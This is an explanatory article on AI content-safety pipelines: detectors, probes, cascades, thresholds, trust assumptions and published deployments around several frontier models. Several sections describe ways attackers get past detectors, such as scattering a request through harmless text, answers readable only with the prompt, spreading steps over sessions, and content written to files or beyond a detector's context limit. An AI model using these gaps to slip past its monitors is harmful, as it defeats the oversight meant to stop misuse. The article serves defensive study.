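# Content-safety pipelines that pair a general language model with a separate detector, and what each part assumes about the other

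## The parts of a moderation pipeline and what a trust assumption is

In a content-safety pipeline, one AI model answers users and at least one separate component judges whether the traffic is harmful. Many chat assistants and customer-service bots run on such pipelines, and developers often call the judging component a guardrail or a guard model. The simplest pipeline has a general model, a detector and an orchestrator. The general model is a general-purpose language model that writes the answers. The detector takes in content and returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score, a category of harm or a written explanation. It may be a small classifier, a language model tuned for safety work or a more elaborate agent. The orchestrator is ordinary software that passes content between the two and acts on the verdict.

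### Two requests through the simplest pipeline

Suppose a student asks a chat service for help with a college chemistry problem, and another user asks it how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the safeguards on the company's Claude models, gives a similar pair of examples. The rules it describes allow chemistry homework but forbid help with synthesizing Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

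The orchestrator receives both messages first, copies each into a template and sends it to the detector. For the homework question, the detector returns "safe", so the orchestrator forwards the question to the general model and delivers the answer to the user. For the nerve agent request, the detector returns "unsafe" with a code for the category of harm, and the orchestrator sends the user a fixed refusal without forwarding the request to the general model.

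Detectors make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. If the detector misses the nerve-agent request, the orchestrator forwards it just as it forwarded the homework, and the only remaining protection is the general model's own training to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to defeat that training. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, formally states that an attack succeeds only if the detector allows the exchange and the general model still produces a harmful answer. If the detector raises a false alarm on the homework because it mentions a toxic reagent, the student gets a refusal even though the general model would have answered well. A harmful answer therefore gets out only if both components fail, but either one can turn the student away.

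### Where a detector stands and what it can set off

Wang and colleagues sort detectors by whether they act before, while, or after the general model runs. An input classifier reads only the prompt, before generation, so it can block a request without the model generating an answer that nobody should see. But it can't check the answer itself. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model recommends stealing one from a zoo. The answer falls under criminal planning even though the question is safe.

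An output classifier reads only the answer, while an exchange classifier also reads the prompt, which helps when an answer looks harmless without the question. A detector that runs during generation can check partial output as it appears. It can also be a probe, a small classifier that reads the general model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to produce each word. A probe needs access to those numbers, so a business that rents a model through an interface usually cannot add one. Detectors can classify a single message or a whole conversation.

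A verdict has no effect until the orchestrator acts on it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents a detector that anyone can download, leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all, to use those conclusions". The orchestrator can block the content, pause the exchange until another check has finished, log the exchange and let it continue, or send it to a human reviewer. It can also reroute the request. In a cascade, a detector that needs little compute screens all traffic, and the orchestrator passes only the suspicious items to a detector that needs more. In a fallback, the orchestrator sends the flagged request to another general model, usually a less capable one, instead of refusing it. Guidance from Oracle also lists warning the user and redacting part of the text. Some services deliver the answer while the detector is still running and intervene afterwards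 if the verdict is bad. Developers must also decide whether content goes through (fail open) or is held back (fail closed) when no verdict arrives.

In its guidance, Oracle also warns teams not to assume that every call to a model passes through the same guardrail. Someone has to connect the detector to each route, so a company may screen its public chat window carefully but run an internal tool on the same general model with no detector.

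### Why developers separate the two jobs

A general model could do all the judging itself, and its developers do train it to refuse. One reason to add a separate detector is to save compute, since a detector has to produce only a few words. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter detector, took 29 milliseconds per input and produced about three tokens (word fragments). GuardReasoner, a detector of the same size that writes out its reasons first, took 792 milliseconds and produced about 285 tokens. The compute needed for the whole safety layer depends on its design. Anthropic puts the extra compute for its current classifiers at roughly 1%, while OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

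Rules also change faster than general models do. Retraining a general model to change one rule in a policy is slow and can disturb its other abilities, whereas updating a separate detector leaves the general model's weights unchanged. With a traditional detector, as OpenAI describes it, people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the classifier learns from the labels without ever seeing the policy, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. A safety reasoner is a language model that takes the written policy as part of its input and reasons over it before giving a verdict, so developers can change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplied policies for young users in this form, ready to paste into the detector. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still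 be more accurate than a reasoner that works from the policy alone.

The remaining reason to add a separate detector is that it gives the pipeline a second chance to catch harm when the general model's training fails. How much this helps depends on whether the two components fail on the same inputs, which cannot be inferred from the number of components.

### From comment filters to guard models

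The first widely used detectors were built for posts written by people. In 2017, a Google team released Perspective API, which flags toxic comments, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, which extended detection to text going into and out of language models, with categories for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

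Inan and colleagues at Meta found four faults in such tools when they considered using them as guardrails for chat assistants. The tools did not distinguish the risk in a user's request from the risk in a model's reply. Each enforced one fixed policy. Customers could reach them only through an interface and could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. In response, Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. It is a seven-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Given a list of harm categories and a conversation, it writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The wording of the instruction determines whether it judges the prompt or the response. *AprielGuard* (2025), a paper from the software company ServiceNow, introduces one of Llama Guard's many successors and compares it with three later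 versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, among others. Detectors that read a policy at run time or reason before the verdict have since overtaken the early guard models, as have better-trained direct classifiers. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 and 4 score 69 and 66 out of 100 at spotting harmful requests, while several newer detectors score between 80 and 84.

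### What an alarm is worth

Those scores are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision, two quantities that matter separately in a live service. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. Many detectors return a score for each item, and the developers choose a threshold above which the orchestrator treats the item as flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate.

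Take 1,000,000 exchanges of which 100 are harmful, and a detector with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and misses five. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Of some 1,095 alarms, 95 are right: a precision of 8.7%, or roughly one alarm in twelve. In general, with h as the harmful share of traffic,

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false-alarm rate × (1 − h))

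When h is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first, however good the recall.

The harmful share in the example is low but realistic. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and threatening hate in 0.017%. If 0.04% of prompts were harmful, more than a quarter of the same detector's alarms would be correct. In the original example, halving the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic reports that its deployed system refuses harmless queries, would still leave five false alarms for every correct one.

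Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show any of this. The detector in the example is 99.9% accurate, but a useless detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers. Because nearly everything was harmless, the labellers' agreement with the auditors could look arbitrarily high. The researchers therefore drew extra samples from the flagged items and scored those with F1.

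Test sets can make a detector look more precise than it would be on live traffic. Nearly half of the prompts in the Llama Guard data are unsafe (6,769 of 13,997). On that mixture, the same detector from the example would raise about 6,430 correct alarms and seven false ones, a precision above 99.8%. A published precision or F1 score is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic unless the harmful share is similar. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more likely to hold, provided that the live inputs resemble the test inputs. OpenAI's production prompts often did not resemble the texts in public datasets. They were much longer, and models trained on those datasets did badly on them.

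A given detector has no single correct threshold. Qwen3Guard returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the developers decide whether "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues scored the eight-billion-parameter version both ways. Treating "controversial" as safe gave the better F1 on users' requests (83.7 against 76.5), while treating it as unsafe did slightly better on the model's responses (81.3 against 79.1).

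### Trust assumptions

In computer security, to trust a component is to assert a belief that it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures (Schneider, 2018, *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*). Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, call an explicit or implicit choice to trust part of a system in this sense a "trust assumption". Their example is the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run. Most analysts leave it out of a security review, although Ken Thompson showed in his 1983 Turing Award lecture that a compiler can insert backdoors into the programs it produces.

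In a moderation pipeline, a trust assumption is a condition that one component relies on but does not check. A component relies on a condition if its output serves its purpose only when the condition holds. The condition is unchecked if nothing in the running pipeline tests it, even if the developers tested it before launch. Suppose the orchestrator forwards a request whenever the detector's reply begins with "safe". If the orchestrator rejects every reply that is neither "safe" nor "unsafe", it checks the format, and the format is no longer a trust assumption. The correctness of the detector's verdict is still a trust assumption. Such assumptions are part of the pipeline's design, and the designers may never have written them down.

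A component can be accurate on a set of test items and still violate a trust assumption, which is something that another component, or the operator, takes for granted about it. An experiment in *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) shows this with DynaGuard, a detector that receives a list of rules along with the content. An operator who edits the list assumes that the verdicts will change accordingly. In one comparison, DynaGuard had the best accuracy of four models, about 82%. Li, Zhao and Xiao then took unsafe items and deleted only the rule that each item broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard changed its verdict in only 36% of cases, against 64% for a general model half its size and 82% for the same general model with reasoning switched on. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by more than seven points. The original accuracy figure alone would have given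 an operator no reason to doubt that the detector was applying the supplied rules.

A security boundary differs again because software enforces it. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, such as the core of the operating system and ordinary programs. Microsoft intends to fix flaws that breach a boundary. It treats "defense-in-depth" features separately. These add protection but may have limits by design, and Microsoft does not by default fix ways around them. A detector belongs in this second group. For language models, Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes probabilistic defences from deterministic ones, such as blocking known methods of smuggling data out. An orchestrator can enforce a rule that no answer is sent before a "safe" verdict arrives, but the rule cannot guarantee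 that the verdict is correct.

Boundaries rest on assumptions as well. Schneider gives the example of a service that runs in an isolated process, which is safe only if the operating system really isolates it. More generally, he argues that a security mechanism replaces trust in one thing with trust in another, and that an attacker can succeed by making an assumption false. Similarly, a detector reduces the need to trust the general model's refusals but adds a need to trust the detector and its connections. Haley and colleagues note that designers can rarely prove such assumptions hold, because a proof would have to cover both malice and accident. They ask designers for an argument from evidence instead. Six assumptions are common in moderation pipelines.

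| Assumption | Condition that the pipeline relies on | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view | The detector reads the same content as the general model, in a form it can interpret | Harmful material passes in a part or a form that the detector never judged |
| Independent failure | An input that defeats one component is no more likely than others to defeat the other | One attack gets past both |
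| Agreed meaning | The component that receives a verdict reads it as the detector's developers defined it | A correct verdict leads to the wrong action |
| Timely action | The verdict arrives, and the orchestrator acts on it, before the harm is done | The alarm comes too late or has no effect |
| Division of labour | Each component covers the harms that the other leaves to it | Some harms fall to neither |
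| Cheap false alarms | Flagging a harmless exchange costs users, reviewers and later components little | Refusals and review queues grow, and operators loosen the detector |

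## How two deployed pipelines handle a request

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their detectors for a reader to follow a request from arrival to answer. Both companies run cascades, but they use the low-compute first classifier to look for different things and handle flagged requests differently.

This section follows a request from a graduate student with an ordinary account, who asks for help because an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The request is dual-use because the same answer could help an honest researcher or someone trying to build a weapon, and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking.

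### A virology question sent to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a general model released in September, describes detectors for biology and chemistry, and for cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model to refuse disallowed requests, but the detectors are stricter. They also restrict help that the model isn't trained to refuse, including troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment and improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin. In cybersecurity, they restrict developing exploits that chain several software flaws together, unless the user has special clearance. Astra may begin to answer the student as OpenAI trained it to, and the pipeline may still stop the answer.

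The conversation first passes through a fast topical classifier, which determines only whether the content concerns one of the two domains. That is easier than determining whether it is harmful. OpenAI runs several topical classifiers side by side. Some take activations as input, and others are updated versions of the ones it used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. If any of them flags the conversation, the orchestrator escalates it, so a relevant conversation is missed only when every classifier misses it. This rule produces more false alarms, but a false alarm at this stage uses some compute and does not by itself lead to a refusal. The student's question is plainly about a virus, so it goes on to the next detector. A homework question about how viruses replicate probably does too, while a request for a cake recipe does not.

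The next detector is a safety reasoner, a specially trained model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It determines which category of a threat taxonomy, if any, Astra's answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. Because the reasoner classifies the answer, two people who ask the same question can get different results if Astra gives one a general reply and the other a detailed protocol. The topical classifier has no further part in the decision. The reasoner would probably block a detailed troubleshooting answer to the student. The homework answer matches no high-risk category, so it is sent.

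For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a mechanism that it first deployed with two GPT-5.6 models. Chat services usually stream an answer, delivering it piece by piece as the model writes it. While Astra writes, activation classifiers look for patterns that indicate harmful content may be coming. If they find one, the orchestrator pauses the stream and the conversation goes to the safety reasoner. If the reasoner confirms harm, generation ends. Otherwise, the stream resumes after a delay. A threshold that would cause too many refusals if every alarm ended the answer can be tolerable when most alarms cause only a pause.

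Activation patterns differ between general models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. Developers who replace the general model therefore cannot reuse the old activation classifier unchanged.

The pipeline also relies on the topical classifier to catch relevant conversations, because the safety reasoner receives only those the classifier has flagged and cannot correct a miss. OpenAI reduces the risk by giving the classifier the easy task of identifying the subject. Text about a virus is usually recognizable as such even when its purpose is unclear, so an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent.

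The card also describes a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its user's instructions. This monitor runs separately from the misuse pipeline.

### What outside tests show about Astra's detectors

OpenAI tested the misuse monitor on hard cases, including borderline conversations from live traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples. In offline tests, it found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a much more general model.

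The card also reports a test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra also refused more of the benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. SecureBio counted both detector blocks and evasive replies from the model as refusals, so the figures do not separate the detectors' contribution from the model's.

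OpenAI released the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026, together with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) distinguishes the general model's refusals from the classifiers' effect, because the testers received versions with the biological classifiers on and off. One benchmark consists of requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused these requests, whereas every version with the full production safeguards refused them throughout the assessment. The classifiers were probably blocking requests that the general model would have answered. A tester with access only to the production version would have seen every request refused, with no sign that the general model rarely refused them itself. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version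 that refused every request.

### How the user's account changes the outcome

The result of a request can also depend on who sends it. OpenAI's trusted access programs give vetted biologists and security specialists more permissive settings. Under one of these programs, Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit (a small piece of code that demonstrates a flaw is real), compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. Some limits remain even with Daybreak Blue, under which Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests. If the student's laboratory had clearance under the biology program, the troubleshooting answer might go through.

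OpenAI also applies stricter settings to accounts it assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, it switches Astra to a more conservative boundary that rules out most dual-use help in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). It also gives the monitoring systems more context for these users. Here the detectors' findings change how the general model responds beyond the one answer they blocked.

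OpenAI needs some memory of this kind because an attacker can split a project into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts. A detector that checks one answer at a time would pass every step. When an account reaches a defined risk threshold, OpenAI may therefore escalate it to a deeper automated review and in some cases to a human. Repeated attempts to chain exploits or to get usable biological help that the policy forbids count toward that threshold. These could include rephrasing a blocked question over a month.

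After a review, OpenAI may add monitoring, tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, cut off the most advanced capabilities in that domain, or suspend or ban the account. Enforcement is harder to target when another company builds a product on Astra, because thousands of people may then share one account. OpenAI lets such a company attach a safety identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against the person responsible without affecting the company's other customers.

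### How a probe turns activations into a running score

Anthropic's pipeline also begins with activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline's probe, which is a very simple classifier. At every token, each layer of the general model produces a long list of activations. The probe multiplies each number from every layer by a fixed weight learned in training, then adds up the results. A high total means that the activations resemble those that accompany harmful exchanges.

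A single token can produce a high total by accident, so the probe smooths the totals into a running score. If a is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

raw score: z(t) = w · a(t) + b

running score: s(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × s(t − 1)

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. Suppose that α is 0.2, that the running score stands at −4, and that the alarm threshold is 0. One stray token with a raw score of +6 lifts the running score to −2. If the next token returns to −4, the running score sinks to −2.4 and no alarm follows. But if the raw score stays at +6, the running score goes from −2 to −0.4 and then to +0.88, crossing the threshold at the third token. The probe has to store only one number between tokens, which makes the method convenient in a live service.

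The probe adds little computation because the general model has already produced the activations it uses while writing the answer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter detector would need about eight billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

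Training the probe is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the live probe must score an answer that is still unfinished. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one then turns to weapons. Ordinary training would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe would learn to give it an uninformative score of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by the exponential of its smoothed score, so the tokens the probe scores as most harmful count most. The probe can then give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a heavy one. This matches live use, where one flag is enough to cut off the rest of the answer.

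On a stored set of about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, attacks succeeded most often against a probe trained without the smoothing or the weighting, and least often against one trained with both. With both techniques and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues plot such a score for a probe they built at the AI company Reflection AI. Over 19 tokens of a harmful request, the score climbs from near zero until it crosses the alert threshold. Their probe uses a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation forward, whereas Anthropic's uses a moving average. They also want the score to fall if the general model refuses the request, because the refusal is harmless and should reach the user. If the model later begins to help, the score should rise in time for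 the orchestrator to intervene. A probe cannot learn to distinguish refusing from helping when a whole conversation has a single label, so they divided conversations into chunks and labelled each one.

### The cascade around Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cunningham and colleagues built their production system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they trained its detectors to recognize help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe monitors every exchange while the model is generating. If its score exceeds a threshold, the orchestrator escalates the exchange to an exchange classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's score still counts after that:

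final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose positive scores in Anthropic's system point to harm, and the system refuses when the final score is above zero. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the exchange continues. If the classifier gives −2 instead, the final score is 1.1 − 0.9 = +0.2, and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. This weighted sum works only if a score of +2 means roughly the same thing from either detector. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety reasoner can clear an exchange regardless of what the topical classifiers returned.

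From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers measured the system in a shadow deployment, a trial in which new software processes live traffic in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one exchange for every 110 escalated. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

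The cascade can escalate so many exchanges because screening with a probe takes almost no compute. If running the Haiku-sized classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, an earlier version of the cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. In that version, a language model about a third of the classifier's size screened everything and escalated about 10%, so screening made up 77% of the total. With a probe, the classifier reads only 5.5% of the traffic, and the total is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the earlier total, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

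The remaining 94.5% of exchanges never reach the classifier. For these, the pipeline relies on the probe to catch anything harmful, just as OpenAI's relies on its topical classifiers. The probe's task is harder because it has to recognize harmful exchanges and jailbreak attempts, not just a subject, but this means that an ordinary biology question need not go to the classifier. The classifier's check matters most for scientists, since the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. Combining the two detectors also gave better protection than either alone, apparently because they make somewhat different mistakes.

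Anthropic tested the system by paying people to attack it. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all eight forbidden questions. Nobody found one. They did find one serious weakness, an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The result is strong, but it depends on who was attacking. Participants in the same program had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, which used more compute, but expert attackers outside the program later found some with automated tools and a great deal of effort.

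Developers who build cascades of this kind assume that the detector that needs more compute is also more accurate, at least on doubtful cases. Alfano and colleagues agree that probes have usually been less accurate than language-model classifiers, which is why developers pair them. In their own tests on cyber misuse, however, the probe did better. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of benign conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%. A pipeline that ran this probe first and then let the monitor decide alone would discard many correct alarms. Developers therefore have to test the order of a cascade for each kind of harm. Anthropic's weighted sum is a partial safeguard because a high probe score can outweigh the classifier's score.

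### Claude Fable and the switch to another model

Anthropic handles flags differently on Claude Fable, its most capable line of generally available models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity that make it suitable for general release. When Anthropic launched the line in June 2026, it described Fable's classifiers as an extension of its earlier work with wider coverage. That description does not establish that the classifiers use the probe and weighted sum of the January design.

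Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, explains what happens to a request sent to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. Classifiers check every request. They cover dual-use virology, among other subjects, so they will probably flag the student's question about the failing experiment. The system then reruns the question in the same conversation on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. The student sees a notice that the model has switched, and the answer carries the name of the model that wrote it. OpenAI's pipeline would probably have withheld the answer, whereas Anthropic's provides one from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous in this field.

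The destination depends on the subject. The Opus models have classifiers and fallback routes of their own, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out:

| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Building frontier language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
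| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

Fable sends flagged cyber requests directly to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers on Opus 5 would often flag them again and pass them on to Opus 4.8 anyway. Opus 5 can take the biology requests that Fable and Opus 5.5 hand over because it has no biology fallback of its own. Anthropic judges it less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that could lead to serious risk. A flag on Fable therefore means only that Fable should not answer. The safeguards on the fallback model determine whether any model should, and they may also block the request.

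Anthropic now blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, with no fallback to another model. People can use such requests for distillation, which is training a competing model on Claude's output. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8.

The checks cover everything Fable reads, including stored memory, web search results, files and material from connected services. A page the model has looked up can therefore trigger a switch to Opus even if the user typed nothing sensitive. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user changes back. Changing back may trigger another switch, because the original question is still part of the conversation. Editing that message often helps.

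Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Businesses that use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a stop reason and no replacement answer. Anthropic's billing rules show that a block can come before the model has written anything or partway through an answer.

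According to the June announcement, more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, so up to one in 20 may have included a switch. The January system refused one query in 2,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, since one session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover far more subjects. Still, Fable's higher rate is consistent with the milder consequences of a flag. Anthropic deliberately drew Fable's boundaries wide, and a user who loses Fable for one conversation still gets help from Opus.

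### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports the research behind that deployment, which concerns cyberattacks and examines only the user's prompt. The researchers tested a cascade that treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. The system sends the prompts in between, about 8% of cases, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the tests, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error margins were wide.

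In this design, a probe can flag a prompt without a second check if its confidence is high enough. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes this feature in its own cascade. It saves compute on obvious attacks, but no later stage can correct a high-confidence false alarm. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployed probes, which does not establish that Gemini runs this particular cascade. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on very long ones until they changed the probe's design, and that their methods did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

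### The two companies compared

Anthropic appears twice in the table because its January paper and its Fable help page describe different systems.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 design | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detectors read | Messages in all conversations, partly through activations; the safety reasoner classifies the answer | Activations for every exchange; prompt and answer together for the 5.5% that the probe escalates | Every request, plus memory, files, search results and material from connected services |
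| What decides | The safety reasoner, with settings that depend on the user's clearance | A weighted sum of the probe's and the classifier's scores | Classifiers for particular subjects; the subject determines the fallback model |
| What happens on a flag | The stream may pause; the system blocks a high-risk answer; repeated attempts can lead to a review or a ban | The system refuses | An Opus model answers the request, or the system blocks it outright |
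| What the user is told | OpenAI warns in advance that checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and may invite the user to apply for trusted access | The user receives a refusal | A notice announces the switch, and a label names the model that answered |

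## Whether the detector sees what the general model sees

The OpenAI and Anthropic pipelines both depend on the shared-view assumption that the detector receives all the content that determines what an answer means, and can interpret that content as well as the general model can. Suppose a user attaches a scanned letter in Yoruba and asks for advice on it. If the orchestrator sends the detector only the typed question, the detector lacks the content it needs. If the orchestrator sends a full transcription but the detector's training data contained almost no Yoruba, the detector may still return the wrong verdict. Engineers fix the first fault by changing how the components are connected and the second by changing the detector, and evidence that one part of the assumption holds is not evidence that the other does.

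### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Some exchanges look harmful only when the prompt and answer are read together, partly because weak clues add up. Suppose there is one harmful exchange for every 1,000 harmless ones, and a certain kind of prompt is 50 times as common in harmful exchanges as in harmless ones. Such a prompt raises the odds of harm from 1:1,000 to 1:20, which is still too low to justify a refusal. An equally suspicious answer, read alone, gives the same odds. If the two clues are independent, a detector that reads both can multiply the odds by 50 again, to 5:2 in favor of harm. Two separate classifiers would let the exchange through unless the orchestrator combined their scores.

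Combining the scores of an input classifier and an output classifier doesn't help when the prompt changes what the answer means. The answer "the second one, but use twice as much" could be about fertilizer or about a sedative for somebody's drink, and an output classifier that sees only the answer cannot distinguish the two. An input classifier would probably catch a blunt question about the sedative, so an attacker needs a question and an answer that each look harmless on their own.

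Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of weakness in Anthropic's previous system, which had separate input and output classifiers. Some attacks scattered the forbidden request through harmless material, so the input classifier never received it in one piece. In others, the model worded its answer so that it made sense only to a reader who had the prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with one exchange classifier, which checks the prompt before generation starts, then checks the growing answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. This also helps against scattered requests, because the model often reassembles the pieces as it begins to answer, and the result looks suspicious.

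To compare the two systems, Anthropic used paid attackers and eight forbidden questions, as it later did with the January design. For each question, language models drew up a checklist of key information from an unguarded model's answer, then graded the attackers' results against it. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model on more than five of the eight questions. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, so that neither could do better by refusing more.

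| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General model guarded | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, found after 27 hours on average | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Relative compute | 100 | 150 |
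| Share of live queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older system, and it refused fewer live queries. But the counts are small. Participants found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the older system's rate. If the systems were equally strong and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. A later test makes luck a less likely explanation. A cascade of two exchange classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as in the exchange classifier's earlier test, although Anthropic had by then changed the bounties and half of the questions.

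The systems also guarded different general models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that the whole system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the classifiers. The difference in detector size is a more serious problem. The older system used a small language model to read the answers, while the newer system's exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model, which is why the compute rose by about half. Because the newer system had both more context and a bigger model to judge each answer, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

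### Content that never reaches the detector

An exchange classifier reads only the prompt and the answer, but a general model can also put harmful material elsewhere. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* that classifiers that read only the first instruction and the final reply can miss harmful text a coding agent has written to a file.

When the detector accepts less text than the general model, it may not receive all of a long conversation. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector that Meta built to catch jailbreaks, accepts 512 tokens at a time, and Llama Guard 2 accepts about 8,000. A detector with an 8,000-token limit can receive only a quarter of a 32,000-token conversation. If the orchestrator sends only the latest messages, the detector won't receive any earlier instructions needed to interpret them.

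In its tests, ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* worked around the 512-token limit by splitting long inputs into overlapping pieces and using the highest score. Every word then reaches the detector, but the detector still judges each piece without the others, much as separate classifiers judge a prompt and its answer. Splitting also creates more chances for a false alarm. Even without overlap, 32,000 tokens make 63 pieces. If each piece had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole conversation would be about 6%.

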